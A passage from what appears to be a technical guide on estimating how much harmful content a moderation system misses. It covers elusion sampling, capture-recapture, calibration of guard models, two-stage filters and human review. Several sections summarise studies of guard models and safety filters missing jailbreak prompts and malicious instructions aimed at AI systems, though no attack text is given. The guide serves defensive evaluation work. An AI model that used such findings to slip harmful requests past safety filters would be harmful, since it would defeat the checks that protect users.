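Labeling a random sample of unflagged posts takes much less work. Lawyers who use software to sort documents call this an *elusion test*. It is becoming the preferred check in their field, partly because other methods become too laborious when relevant documents are rare, according to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence.

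The *elusion rate*, e, is the share of unflagged posts that are harmful. If the model caught T harmful posts and left U posts unflagged, then

recall = T / (T + e × U)

Suppose labellers read 2,000 unflagged posts in the running example and find 6 harmful ones. The elusion rate is 0.3%, which implies about 298 misses among all unflagged posts (0.003 × 99,260). Estimated recall is then 690 / (690 + 298), or 70%, close to the true 69%.

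An elusion rate of 0.3% has to be compared with prevalence, which is 1% in this traffic. A model that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 1%, yet its recall would be zero.

Six misses is also a small count, so another sample of 2,000 could easily have contained three or ten. The exact 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.11% to 0.65%. That is 109 to 648 misses, so recall could be from 52% to 86%.

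The next table shows how the interval narrows if labellers keep finding 3 misses per 1,000 posts.

| Posts labelled | Misses found | Likely number of misses | Likely recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 61 to 868 | 44 to 92% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 109 to 648 | 52 to 86% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 201 to 425 | 62 to 77% |
| 20,000 | 60 | 227 to 383 | 64 to 75% |

The width of the confidence interval depends almost entirely on how many misses the labellers find. A platform with a hundred times the traffic would need about the same sample size, but a platform with rarer misses would need a larger sample. Wei and colleagues aim to estimate the elusion rate to within a fifth of its value. With simple random sampling, that takes about 2,200 labels for a set of news comments where 4.1% of the unflagged comments were toxic, and about 31,000 at the running example's rate of 0.31%.

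Advertised margins of error can hide how imprecise a recall estimate is. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, complain that vendors describe a sample of 2,400 as having a margin of 2%. That margin applies to a percentage of all the sampled documents, but the margin for recall is several times larger. In the running example, the sample of 2,000 posts has a nominal margin of about 2 points, but the interval for recall is 34 points wide.

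The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also works badly with so few misses. In the running example it would put recall between 56% and 92%, which is too optimistic at both ends. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that in many cases such intervals contain the true recall less often than they should. His preferred method allows for uncertainty in both the flagged and unflagged piles. It simulates many plausible counts of harmful posts in each pile, calculates recall for each pair of counts and reports the middle 95% of the results.

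Small samples also tend to overestimate recall. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 documents from each pile give an average estimate of 31%. In the running example, labellers who read only 500 unflagged posts have about a one in five chance of finding no misses, which would give an estimate of 100% recall. The exact interval would still extend down to 49%. Webber points out that a team measuring its own system has a perverse incentive to sample less if it reports only the estimate, so anyone commissioning such a measurement should insist on the interval.

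### Errors by the labellers

The elusion method assumes that labellers recognize a harmful post when they read one. Of the 310 misses, 70 are plain and 240 are disguised. If labellers understood only half of the disguised ones, the platform would, on average, estimate 190 misses and a recall of 78%. A larger sample would make these wrong estimates look more certain. As with a test set, labellers therefore need to know the communities whose posts they read and shouldn't know what the model decided.

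Grossman and Cormack argue that the possible error has no limit when assessors know or can guess how an item was coded earlier. A platform can keep assessors from knowing or guessing this by mixing flagged posts into the same queue.

Human reviewers also cause misses when they clear harmful posts that the model flagged. An elusion sample can't include these misses, because it is drawn only from unflagged posts. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. If reviewers wrongly clear 10% of the 690 harmful posts that the model flagged, the recall of the whole process drops from 69% to 62%. Grossman and Cormack give an example of a three-stage process in which recalls of 70%, 80% and 75% multiply to an overall recall of 42%.

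### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Labellers find more misses per hour if they read posts that scored just below the threshold for flagging. Favouring these posts doesn't bias the estimate as long as every post has a known chance of selection. The platform can divide unflagged posts into groups by score, estimate the misses in each group and add up the results. Wei and colleagues simulated this with a keyword filter and a separate scoring model, and the best design needed about half as many labels as random sampling. If the scoring model is poor, the platform needs more labels, but the estimate is still unbiased.

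How much a platform gains from sampling more heavily near the threshold depends on where its misses are. Suppose that 3,000 of the unflagged posts score just below the threshold and the other 96,260 score far below it. The table compares labeling 2,000 unflagged posts chosen at random with labeling 1,000 from each group.

| Where the 310 misses are | Typical error, random sample | Typical error, 1,000 labels per group |
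|---|---|---|
| 280 near the threshold, 30 far below | about 120 misses | about 60 misses |
| 120 near the threshold, 190 far below | about 120 misses | about 135 misses |

If most misses are borderline, the grouped sample halves the error, which would take four times as many labels with a random sample. If disguise has given most of them very low scores, the grouped sample does slightly worse than a random one. On average, the labellers would find only two misses in the low-scoring group, each representing about 96 posts. They would have a 14% chance of finding none, in which case the platform would estimate recall at about 85%. Even the best division of labels, with nearly nine in ten going to the low-scoring group, reduces the typical error only to about 110.

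Pinterest runs a system of this kind every day. It follows the approach that Facebook (2019) described for its own platform, which was to label a sample of the content that people had seen. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest considers every item that received at least one view that day and gives it a weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The system draws between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy, and labels them with a language model that can also read images. Items with more weight are more likely to be drawn. To estimate the share of views that went to violating content, the system counts each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Using risk scores as well as views made violating items 6 to 11 times more common in the sample.

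The small constant matters for disguised material because without it, an item with a risk score of zero could never enter the sample. Even with the constant, a disguised post with a score of 0.01 is about 50 times less likely to be drawn than a borderline post with a score of 0.5 and the same number of views. Coded posts that circulate in a small group also get few views, which makes them even less likely to be drawn.

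Dobi and colleagues simulated the effect of worse risk scores. The estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderately worse scores and by 63% with much worse ones. Relying too heavily on the scores widened the intervals even more. When the simulation raised the scores to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores because a few unlikely draws dominated the estimate.

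Pinterest's measure differs from recall because it weights posts by views and leaves out harmful posts that the site removed before anyone saw them. A post with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as a post with one. Pinterest also keeps the absolute figures confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, describe a related method that needs no new labels. They use a labelled sample to estimate how likely a violation is at each score, then apply that relationship to new traffic. The method suits experiments on ordinary content. But if writers start disguising harmful posts, those posts get lower scores than before, and the estimated prevalence falls even though the real prevalence hasn't.

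### Searching for posts similar to known violations

Another way to find misses is to look at unflagged posts that resemble flagged ones. Singh and colleagues found the 36 missed images mentioned earlier this way. For each of 336 images that Bluesky had labelled, they retrieved the most similar unlabelled image post from a pool of 40 million. By comparison, their random sample of 1,000 posts contained only four misses of the kinds Bluesky's automated system is meant to catch.

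A similarity search finds many examples quickly, but it can't be used to estimate an elusion rate. It never selects posts unlike anything already caught, and those posts are likely to include new forms of disguise. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* therefore samples 1,000 unmoderated posts by similarity and a separate 1,000 at random.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies this method to two people who independently search for papers to include in a literature survey. If one finds A papers, the other finds B and M papers are on both lists, the estimated total is A × B / M.

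A platform could do this with two moderation models, as long as reviewers check the flags from both. User reports are harder to use as the second source, since users can't report a post that the platform has already removed.

The calculation works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that one source's chance of finding a post doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Disguise breaks this condition. Suppose the second model catches 80% of plain harmful posts and 20% of disguised ones.

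| | Plain | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first model | 630 | 60 | 690 |
| Caught by the second model | 560 | 60 | 620 |
| Caught by both | 504 | 12 | 516 |
| Actual number | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The formula gives 690 × 620 / 516, or 829 harmful posts in total. The platform would conclude that both models together had missed only 35, when they had missed 206. It would estimate the first model's recall at 83%, when the true figure is 69%.

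Estimating the totals for plain and disguised posts separately gives the right numbers here, 700 and 300. But this works only because the two models are independent within each group, and real models probably aren't. If neither model knows some of the codes, the estimate for disguised posts will still be too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that researchers often observe this kind of positive dependence between lists in studies of disease and population.

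Strong language models are likely to miss the same material. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one set, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Capture-recapture may therefore work better if it pairs a leading model with a small open one, although the task was not moderation and both models could still miss the same code even if their errors have a low correlation.

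*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, rejects capture-recapture for the related problem of counting wrongful removals. Obvious mistakes tend to show up both in audits and in users' appeals, and the paper calls the resulting estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness".

### User reports as a ceiling on recall

Agarwal and colleagues propose a safer use of reports. Each confirmed report of a post that the model left up is a known miss, so with C such reports

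recall ≤ T / (T + C)

With 690 caught posts and 40 confirmed reports, recall is at most 94.5%. This is a correct upper bound, although it was far too high as an estimate. The bound holds regardless of who reports or why, because unreported misses can only make the true recall lower. If the platform had promised a recall of 95%, the 40 reports would be enough to show that it had missed that target.

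The ceiling will be too low unless T includes harmful posts removed by every other system that enforces the same policy. The platform must also leave out posts it removed for a different reason, such as a rule change since the first decision.

The ceiling is less useful for disguised posts. Outsiders don't understand the posts and group members don't want to report them, so C stays small and the ceiling stays near 100%. Agarwal and colleagues stress that a lack of contradicting reports is not evidence of good moderation.

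### Labels from a language model

Using a language model to label content makes large samples affordable. Pinterest cut its labelling costs by more than 90% this way. But the labelling model may miss the same violations that the moderation model missed.

Suppose a labelling model recognizes 90% of the plain misses and 20% of the disguised ones. It would find 63 of the 70 plain misses and 48 of the 240 disguised ones, a total of 111, and recall would appear to be 86%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents the same effect on multiple-choice questions. When a model marked the answers of less accurate models, it scored them too generously because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

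False alarms push the estimate the other way. If r is the labelling model's recall and f its false-alarm rate, then

measured elusion rate = r × e + f × (1 − e)

With f at only 0.2%, the labelling model would wrongly mark about 198 of the 98,950 harmless unflagged posts as harmful. Adding the 111 real misses it finds gives 309, which almost matches the true number of 310, but only by accident. Nearly two thirds of the posts counted as misses would be harmless.

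A platform that knows r and f can correct for both errors:

e = (measured elusion rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction needs r for the harmful posts that the first model missed, which is hard to measure. The labelling model's r is 90% on plain harmful posts but 36% on the missed ones. With no false alarms, using the 90% figure raises the estimate from 111 misses to only 123. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring r and f on a subsample from the same random draw, with people checking the labels. That avoids the mismatch, but 2,000 such posts would contain only about six harmful ones, far too few to measure r accurately.

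Labelling models also differ widely in recall. On one Pinterest policy, Claude Opus 4.6 had recall 14 points lower than a single trained reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had recall 4 points higher than the reviewer. Switching models could therefore look like a change in the amount of harmful content.

### Planted examples

A platform can also insert disguised posts whose meaning it knows and count how many the system flags. To avoid exposing users to them, it can run them through a copy of the live system. If the system flags 44 of 200 planted posts, its recall on those kinds of disguise is 22%, give or take about 6 points. Unlike a paired test of the model alone, this test covers the whole process, including any filters that run before the model. Repeating it every week would show any sudden drop in recall after an update.

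The result applies only to the kinds of disguise the platform planted. It doesn't measure how common those kinds are in real traffic, so it can't be used to estimate the number of misses. Like any fixed test, planted posts also become less informative with age.

Planting disguised posts is just as useful for testing the labellers. If they recognize 30 of 50 planted in their queue, they are probably overlooking about 40% of similar posts in the real sample, so each disguised miss they find represents about 1.7 actual misses.

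### Combining the methods

The estimate should be based on a random sample of unflagged posts, read by people who know the communities, with planted posts in the queue to test those readers. Of the combinations considered here, only this one can both estimate overall recall and find disguises that nobody at the platform has listed. A team that can label only 2,000 posts a week can pool five weeks of labels to reach the 10,000 row of the earlier table, but the result will be an average that hides recent changes. Labeling extra posts near the threshold is worthwhile for finding plain misses, but it should not reduce the number of low-scoring posts that get labeled.

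A language model can enlarge the sample if people check both its harmful and its harmless verdicts. In the running example, the labelling model might read 20,000 unflagged posts and mark about 62 as harmful. Reviewers would read all 62 and confirm 22, which represent about 109 misses among all unflagged posts. They would also read a random 2,000 of the posts that the model marked harmless, and might find 4 more misses. Together these results suggest roughly 160 to 620 misses, or a recall of 53 to 81%. When people alone read 2,000 posts, the range was 52 to 86%. Adding the labelling model lowers the upper end of the range but barely changes the lower end, which depends on the misses that only people can recognize.

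Checking confirmed reports and planted posts takes little enough work to do every week between larger random samples. Reports can prove that recall is below a target, and planted posts can show that the system has stopped recognizing a known kind of disguise. Neither can show that recall is high, so the next random sample is still needed even when the weekly checks find no problems.

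## Setting the threshold and adding further checks

The easiest response to too many misses is to lower the threshold. This catches posts that scored just below the old threshold, most of them undisguised. Catching disguised posts that scored near zero usually requires new information, which can come from training, context or a different model.

### The cost rule

Suppose a model gives a post a probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the post alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

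(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. Of 21 posts with exactly that probability of being harmful, one is harmful on average, so flagging them all causes 20 false alarms to prevent one miss. The system's overall precision will be well above 5%, because most flagged posts score higher than the threshold.

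The costs depend on what the platform does with a flagged post, so it may need two thresholds. Suppose reviewing a post costs 1 unit, missing a harmful one costs 20 and wrongly deleting a harmless one costs 30. If p is the probability that a post is harmful and reviewers are always right, the expected cost is 20p for leaving the post up, 1 for reviewing it and 30 × (1 − p) for deleting it without review. The platform should then leave up posts with p below 0.05, delete those with p above about 0.97 and review the rest.

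Stating how serious each kind of error is also helps a platform decide whether to prioritize recall or precision. If its model returns only labels, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", the platform can only choose which labels to treat as flags.

### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores are real probabilities. For example, about 5% of the posts that a calibrated model scores at 0.05 are harmful.

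Calibration depends on the prevalence of harmful texts. If a model is calibrated on a test where half the texts are harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is harmful. In the running example, harmless posts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, a probability of only 8%. The cost rule's threshold of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a score of about 0.84 on the balanced test. A platform that applied 0.05 directly to those scores would flag posts with a chance of being harmful as low as 1 in 1,900. This conversion assumes that harmful posts in live traffic score like those in the test, which is not true when posts are disguised.

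The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. A tester groups the verdicts by the model's confidence in them and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of texts) × |share correct − average confidence|

For example, a model might be 95% confident about 60 texts and right on 80% of them, and 70% confident about 40 others and right on 65%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

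*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audited nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 points on AI responses (MD-Judge), where anything above 10 is considered poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. Single words could also change a model's confidence substantially. Llama Guard 3 was 90.5% sure that a blank prompt was safe, but only 53.1% sure when the prompt contained only the word "unsafe".

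In the audit, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9 points on prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards. That F1 means at least 87% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence can explain at most 13 points of the error. If both figures are correct, the rest must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. The result shows that WildGuard's confidence scores were unreliable on these prompts, but not that most of its verdicts were confident errors.

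Newer guard models are still poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average calibration errors of roughly 10 to 26 points for ten existing models, including versions of Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 4 and the 9B version of ShieldGemma have similar calibration errors, 12.7 and 11.9 points. However, Llama Guard 4's log loss, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily, is four times as high (1.69 against 0.40), so it probably assigns near-total confidence to its wrong answers.

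### Correcting the scores

The standard correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides the raw values behind a score by a constant T before converting them to a probability. The raw values of 2 and 0.5 used earlier gave a probability of 0.82, and with T = 3 they give 0.62. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of texts or move any score across 0.5. It does change some verdicts at a threshold of 0.05, but moving the threshold on the original scores could produce the same changes.

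Hu found that the best temperature T for six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, a sign of severe overconfidence. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Liu and colleagues found that it helped guard models much less. WildGuard's average calibration error on prompts fell from 14.4 to 14.0 points, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1. The two other corrections they tried helped some models and hurt others.

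The difference in method probably explains much of this. Hu chose T on half of the test items and measured the result on the other half, while the guard-model audit chose T on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. A platform should therefore fit the correction on labelled posts from its own traffic, and refit it when the traffic changes.

### Why a lower threshold doesn't recover confident misses

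A model can be well calibrated overall and still score harmful texts very badly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, at 12.7 points, but its error was 31 points on harmful texts and 6 on harmless ones.

The gap can be much wider. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three small detectors of malicious instructions aimed at AI systems. Their miss rates ranged from 1% to 97% depending on the detector and the test data, but the average score of the missed texts was always 0.01 or less. In one case, the overall calibration error was 6 points, which would pass an ordinary audit, while the error on the malicious texts alone was 91 points.

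This happens because harmless texts dominate the average. In the running example, when 30% of harmful posts are disguised, the model misses 240 disguised posts. Even if it scored all of them at zero, they could add at most 240 / 100,000, or 0.24 percentage points, to the calibration error.

Suppose 180 of those 240 posts score close to zero, along with 80,000 harmless ones. To catch the 180, the platform would also have to flag all 80,000 harmless posts. That is about 444 false alarms for each harmful post, while the cost rule allowed 20. Recalibrating the model can't help, because the score doesn't separate the 180 from the 80,000. About 0.2% of the posts in this group are harmful, so a score of about 0.002 would already be well calibrated for all of them.

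Biswas's detectors detect a narrower kind of text than most moderation models do, so near-zero scores may be less common among ordinary disguised posts. A platform can tell whether a lower threshold is worth trying first by checking the scores of the misses in its own paired test.

### A two-stage system

A platform can set a low threshold if a second check removes most of the false alarms. A fast first stage screens everything, and a slower, more thorough second stage checks only what the first one flags.

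For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out content on the subject, which a reasoning model then reviews. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the delivery company DoorDash, which had relied on language models alone. Fast internal models now handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the rest. DoorDash puts the delay at about half a second per check, which can matter in live chat.

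In the running example, suppose the first stage sends 850 of the 1,000 harmful posts and 2% of the harmless ones to the second stage. The second stage then flags 95% of the harmful posts it receives and 3% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Passed to the second stage | 850 | 1,980 | 2,830 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 808 | 59 | 867 |

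With the second stage, recall is 81% and precision is 93%. With 30% of harmful posts disguised, the single model had the same precision but a recall of only 69%. The second stage processes less than 3% of the traffic.

The 81% figure depends on the second stage keeping disguised posts as often as plain ones. Suppose the first stage passed on 665 of the 700 plain posts and 185 of the 300 disguised ones. The next table shows what happens if the second stage still keeps 95% of the plain posts but keeps a smaller share of the disguised ones.

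| Disguised posts kept by the second stage | Plain caught | Disguised caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 632 | 176 | 81% | 93% |
| 50% | 632 | 93 | 72% | 92% |
| 20% | 632 | 37 | 67% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the two stages together catch 669 harmful posts, compared with 690 for the single model. Precision again barely changes. The 20% is pessimistic, because the disguised posts that reach the second stage are probably the ones that are easier to catch. A team can find its own figure by running the disguised half of its paired test through both stages.

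The 3% figure for harmless posts is also doubtful. If the two stages make independent errors, their rates multiply, giving a combined false-alarm rate of 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%. But *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated security testing, warns that two differently prompted models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. The first stage has already wrongly flagged the 1,980 harmless posts, and a similar model may make the same mistake. If the second stage flags 20% of them, there are 396 false alarms and precision falls to 67%.

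No second stage can recover the 150 harmful posts that the first one dropped. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this kind of loss in systems that screen web traffic for attacks. The main model alone caught 99% of a type of attack that was missing from the training data. With a cheap first stage that passed on only the 20% of traffic it ranked highest, the system caught 19% or 79% of the same attacks, depending on which trained model did the ranking. With a first stage built from general rules, without training on attacks, it caught 97%. On a set of recent attacks, however, adding the rules cut detection from 98% to 73%. A first stage therefore needs its own recall test on unfamiliar disguises, even if it is only there to save money.

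Some systems forward only uncertain posts to a second model and accept the first model's confident verdicts in either direction. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the second model reads every text that scores within a chosen margin of the threshold. A wider margin misses less but costs more to run. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 forwards scores from 0.10 to 0.20, and a margin of 0.15 forwards everything from 0 to 0.30, which makes the second model the main expense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this design depends entirely on the first model's calibration. If that model is overconfident, it fails to forward hard cases it can't handle, and accuracy falls without warning.

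### Training on disguised examples

Training gives a model the knowledge it lacked, and the reported gains are large. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 labelled prompts, 773 of them harmful. Each prompt came with a short analysis of its intent, written by GPT-4o-mini, and the model learned to produce such an analysis before its verdict. On a test of 1,699 prompts, recall rose from 66.3% to 86.3%, while precision fell from 91.9% to 82.1%.

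Nearly half of the test prompts use fiction, role-play or similar framing, and some of those are harmless. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful prompts caught | 51.3% | 92.1% |
| Plain harmful prompts caught | 78.7% | 81.6% |
| Harmless lookalikes flagged | about 7% | about 28% |
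| Other harmless prompts flagged | about 2.5% | about 3% |

The trained model catches about 150 more harmful prompts and raises about 100 more false alarms, almost all of them on the lookalikes. (The paper reports 34 false alarms before training, but its precision and recall imply 44.) This trade-off is good on this test, but it would be worse on a platform for fiction writers, where harmless role-play is common and harmful requests are rare.

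The written analysis contributed less than the training itself. A version that Lin and colleagues trained on the verdicts alone caught 84.5% of the disguised prompts and had a higher overall F1 than the full method (0.860 against 0.842). Asking the original model to write an analysis, without any training, gave no benefit, and the model caught 48.7% of the disguised prompts.

Half of the training prompts came from the same collection as the test, so the model had been trained on similar disguises. The paper also doesn't compare the models at the same false-alarm rate. Some of the gain may therefore come from flagging more prompts overall, which a lower threshold would also have achieved. The results come from a single training run.

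Including disguised harmless texts in the training data should reduce false positives, because the model can't treat disguise alone as a sign of harm. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs neutral and toxic sentences with altered versions of both. Training on these pairs improved detection of altered toxic text and preserved performance on ordinary text. Pinneri and Louizos instead trained guard models to give paraphrases of the same text similar scores, which made the verdicts more consistent and improved calibration.

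Training a classifier takes time and needs examples. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which work from a written policy. For a new code with only a handful of known examples, a team can add an explanation to the policy the same day and train a classifier later.

### Normalising text

*Normalising* converts unusual characters and formatting to a standard form before the model scores a text. It takes little compute and works well on the narrow class of disguises it addresses. In *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, a detector trained on unprocessed text caught 86% of the texts with one kind of character-level alteration and 74% of those with another. Normalising the texts at scoring time raised both figures to 97%.

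The same study found that normalising the training data does harm, because it removes altered examples the detector could have learned from. It works best to train on text as people wrote it and normalise only when scoring.

Normalisation can't restore meaning that depends on word choice. In *NormDetect* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, normalisation left recall unchanged on texts with paraphrasing, misspelling or alternative spelling. The overall gain for moderation teams will probably be small, since few of the misses that Hartmann and colleagues examined involved altered spelling. Normalisation probably adds few false alarms, though neither study measured this on moderation.

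### Reasoning before the verdict

A model that reasons before it answers can work out an indirect meaning, but its scores become harder to use. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and AI responses as safe or unsafe, and tested it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved its overall accuracy. At the default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts and flagged 15.3% of the safe ones.

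When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it. As in Meta's study, reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A stricter threshold removes few of these false alarms unless it also drops many correct flags.

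In the running example, a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate allows 990 false alarms. Under that limit, the version with reasoning would catch 138 of the 1,000 harmful posts, and the version without it would catch 400. Reasoning is therefore a poor choice for a single model that reads all the traffic under a strict limit. It fits better in a second stage that reads 2,830 posts, where even a fairly high false-alarm rate produces a manageable number of errors. Averaging the two versions' scores also recovered most of the strengths of each.

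The models in this study are small or from early 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. The study also doesn't report separate results for disguised texts. Even so, anyone who turns on a model's reasoning should remeasure recall at the false-alarm rate the platform uses.

### Combining filters

A platform can also run a second filter on the posts that the first one didn't flag, and flag whatever either filter catches. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this *screening*, as opposed to *confirmation*, where both filters must flag a post. Screening can recover posts that the first filter missed, while confirmation can only add to the number missed. But screening adds false alarms, and the second filter has to check nearly all the traffic.

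The single model catches 690 harmful posts with 50 false alarms. If a second filter reads the other 99,260 posts, catches 124 of the 310 misses and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless posts, or 495, recall rises from 69% to 81% and precision falls from 93% to 60%. That adds four false alarms for each additional harmful post caught, well within the limit of 20. If both filters miss mostly the same posts and the second catches only 20 of the 310, it adds about 25 false alarms for each one, which exceeds the limit, so the second filter isn't worth using.

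Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters against a range of techniques for getting harmful answers out of chatbots. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. The filters therefore have different weaknesses, so a combination could catch material that a single filter would miss, but the study doesn't establish that a platform could run all six at an acceptable cost.

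The researchers also measured false alarms, on harmless prompts that covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 6% |
| GradSafe | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% |

A system that flags text whenever any of its filters does would flag everything if it included PromptGuard, which flagged everything on its own. With only the other five filters, its false-alarm rate would be between 14%, if their false alarms overlap completely, and 43%, if they never overlap. If the false alarms were independent, the rate would be about 36%. The rate would be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer sensitive topics. Recall would drop against writers who adapt to the filters.

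Two filters chosen for their different weaknesses are likely to offer a better trade-off than five. The paired test can identify the best second filter, which is the one that catches the most disguised messages the first one misses, at a false-alarm rate the platform can tolerate.

### Context from the conversation and the account

Some moderation systems judge each message in isolation. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, which filters chat on the streaming site Twitch, and found a recall of 22% on hateful messages. About 90% of the misses contained no profanity. Reordering the messages never changed a verdict, so AutoMod appeared to ignore the conversation.

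The surrounding messages can show what a phrase means, and an account's history can make a harmless reading less likely. Among the posts that scored near zero in the earlier example, the odds of harm were 180 to 80,000. Suppose that 30% of an account's previous posts were harmful. The account's odds of harm are then 3 to 7, about 42 times the platform's average of 1 to 99. If account history and wording are independent clues, the probability that a post from this account that scored near zero is harmful rises from 0.2% to about 9%, which is above the threshold of 0.05.

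About ten in eleven of those posts would still be harmless, so the platform should review them rather than delete them automatically. Account history also doesn't help with new accounts, and it can count against people who have since changed their behaviour.

Connections between accounts are another clue. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* summarises a survey by Google researchers that covers systems for finding groups of accounts with similar wording and posting patterns. One such system, built to detect machine-written spam reviews, improved precision by 44% over earlier methods. Coded hate speech differs because its writers may share only the code. The evidence that context helps detect disguised posts is therefore mostly indirect, and a platform should test how much it helps on posts the platform has missed before storing more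 user data.

### Human review

People can recognise disguises that no model in the system can detect, but only in posts that reach them. Platforms commonly send reviewers the posts on which the model is least confident. Hu tested this policy on six general-purpose models, which averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. If people reviewed the half of the texts on which the models were least confident, the average error rate on the remaining half would be 15%, compared with 26% across all the texts.

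The benefit varied with how well each model's confidence tracked its errors. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17% to 8%. For OLMo-2-7B, which missed more than half of the harmful texts, it fell only from 32% to 25%. OLMo made many of its errors with high confidence, so they stayed in the half that nobody reviewed. Temperature scaling can't change this, because it keeps the texts in the same order of confidence.

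A large platform also cannot review half of its traffic. At 30 seconds a post, reviewing half of the running example would take about 417 hours. Reviewing the 2,830 posts from the loose first stage would take about 24 hours, and reviewers who know the communities concerned could serve as the second stage. That would keep false alarms low, but the 150 posts that the first stage dropped would remain unread. Reviewers should therefore spend some time on randomly chosen low-scoring posts, which also supply new disguised examples for training.

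Showing reviewers the model's explanation can undermine their independence. According to Help Net Security, research covered in the Google survey found that fluent writing makes moderators more likely to accept incorrect explanations, and that a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its verdict. A reviewer who first reads a model's explanation of why a coded post is innocent may agree with it. Like labellers, reviewers should judge the post before they see the model's verdict.

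## Reading published claims about moderation quality

Outsiders can't sample a platform's unflagged posts, so they have to judge its moderation from the figures the company publishes. Most of those figures cover the posts the company removed and leave out the ones it missed, including disguised material.

### What the common measures leave out

The table below gives the common measures for the running example as the disguised share of harmful posts grows, assuming that the platform deletes every flagged post and that 10 of the 50 people whose posts it wrongly deletes win an appeal. Users report one in five of the missed plain posts and one in a hundred of the missed disguised posts, and the platform then removes the reported posts too. Prevalence is calculated as if every unflagged post gets the same number of views and flagged posts get none.

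| Measure | Cells it uses | None disguised | 30% disguised | 70% disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Caught, missed | 90% | 69% | 41% |
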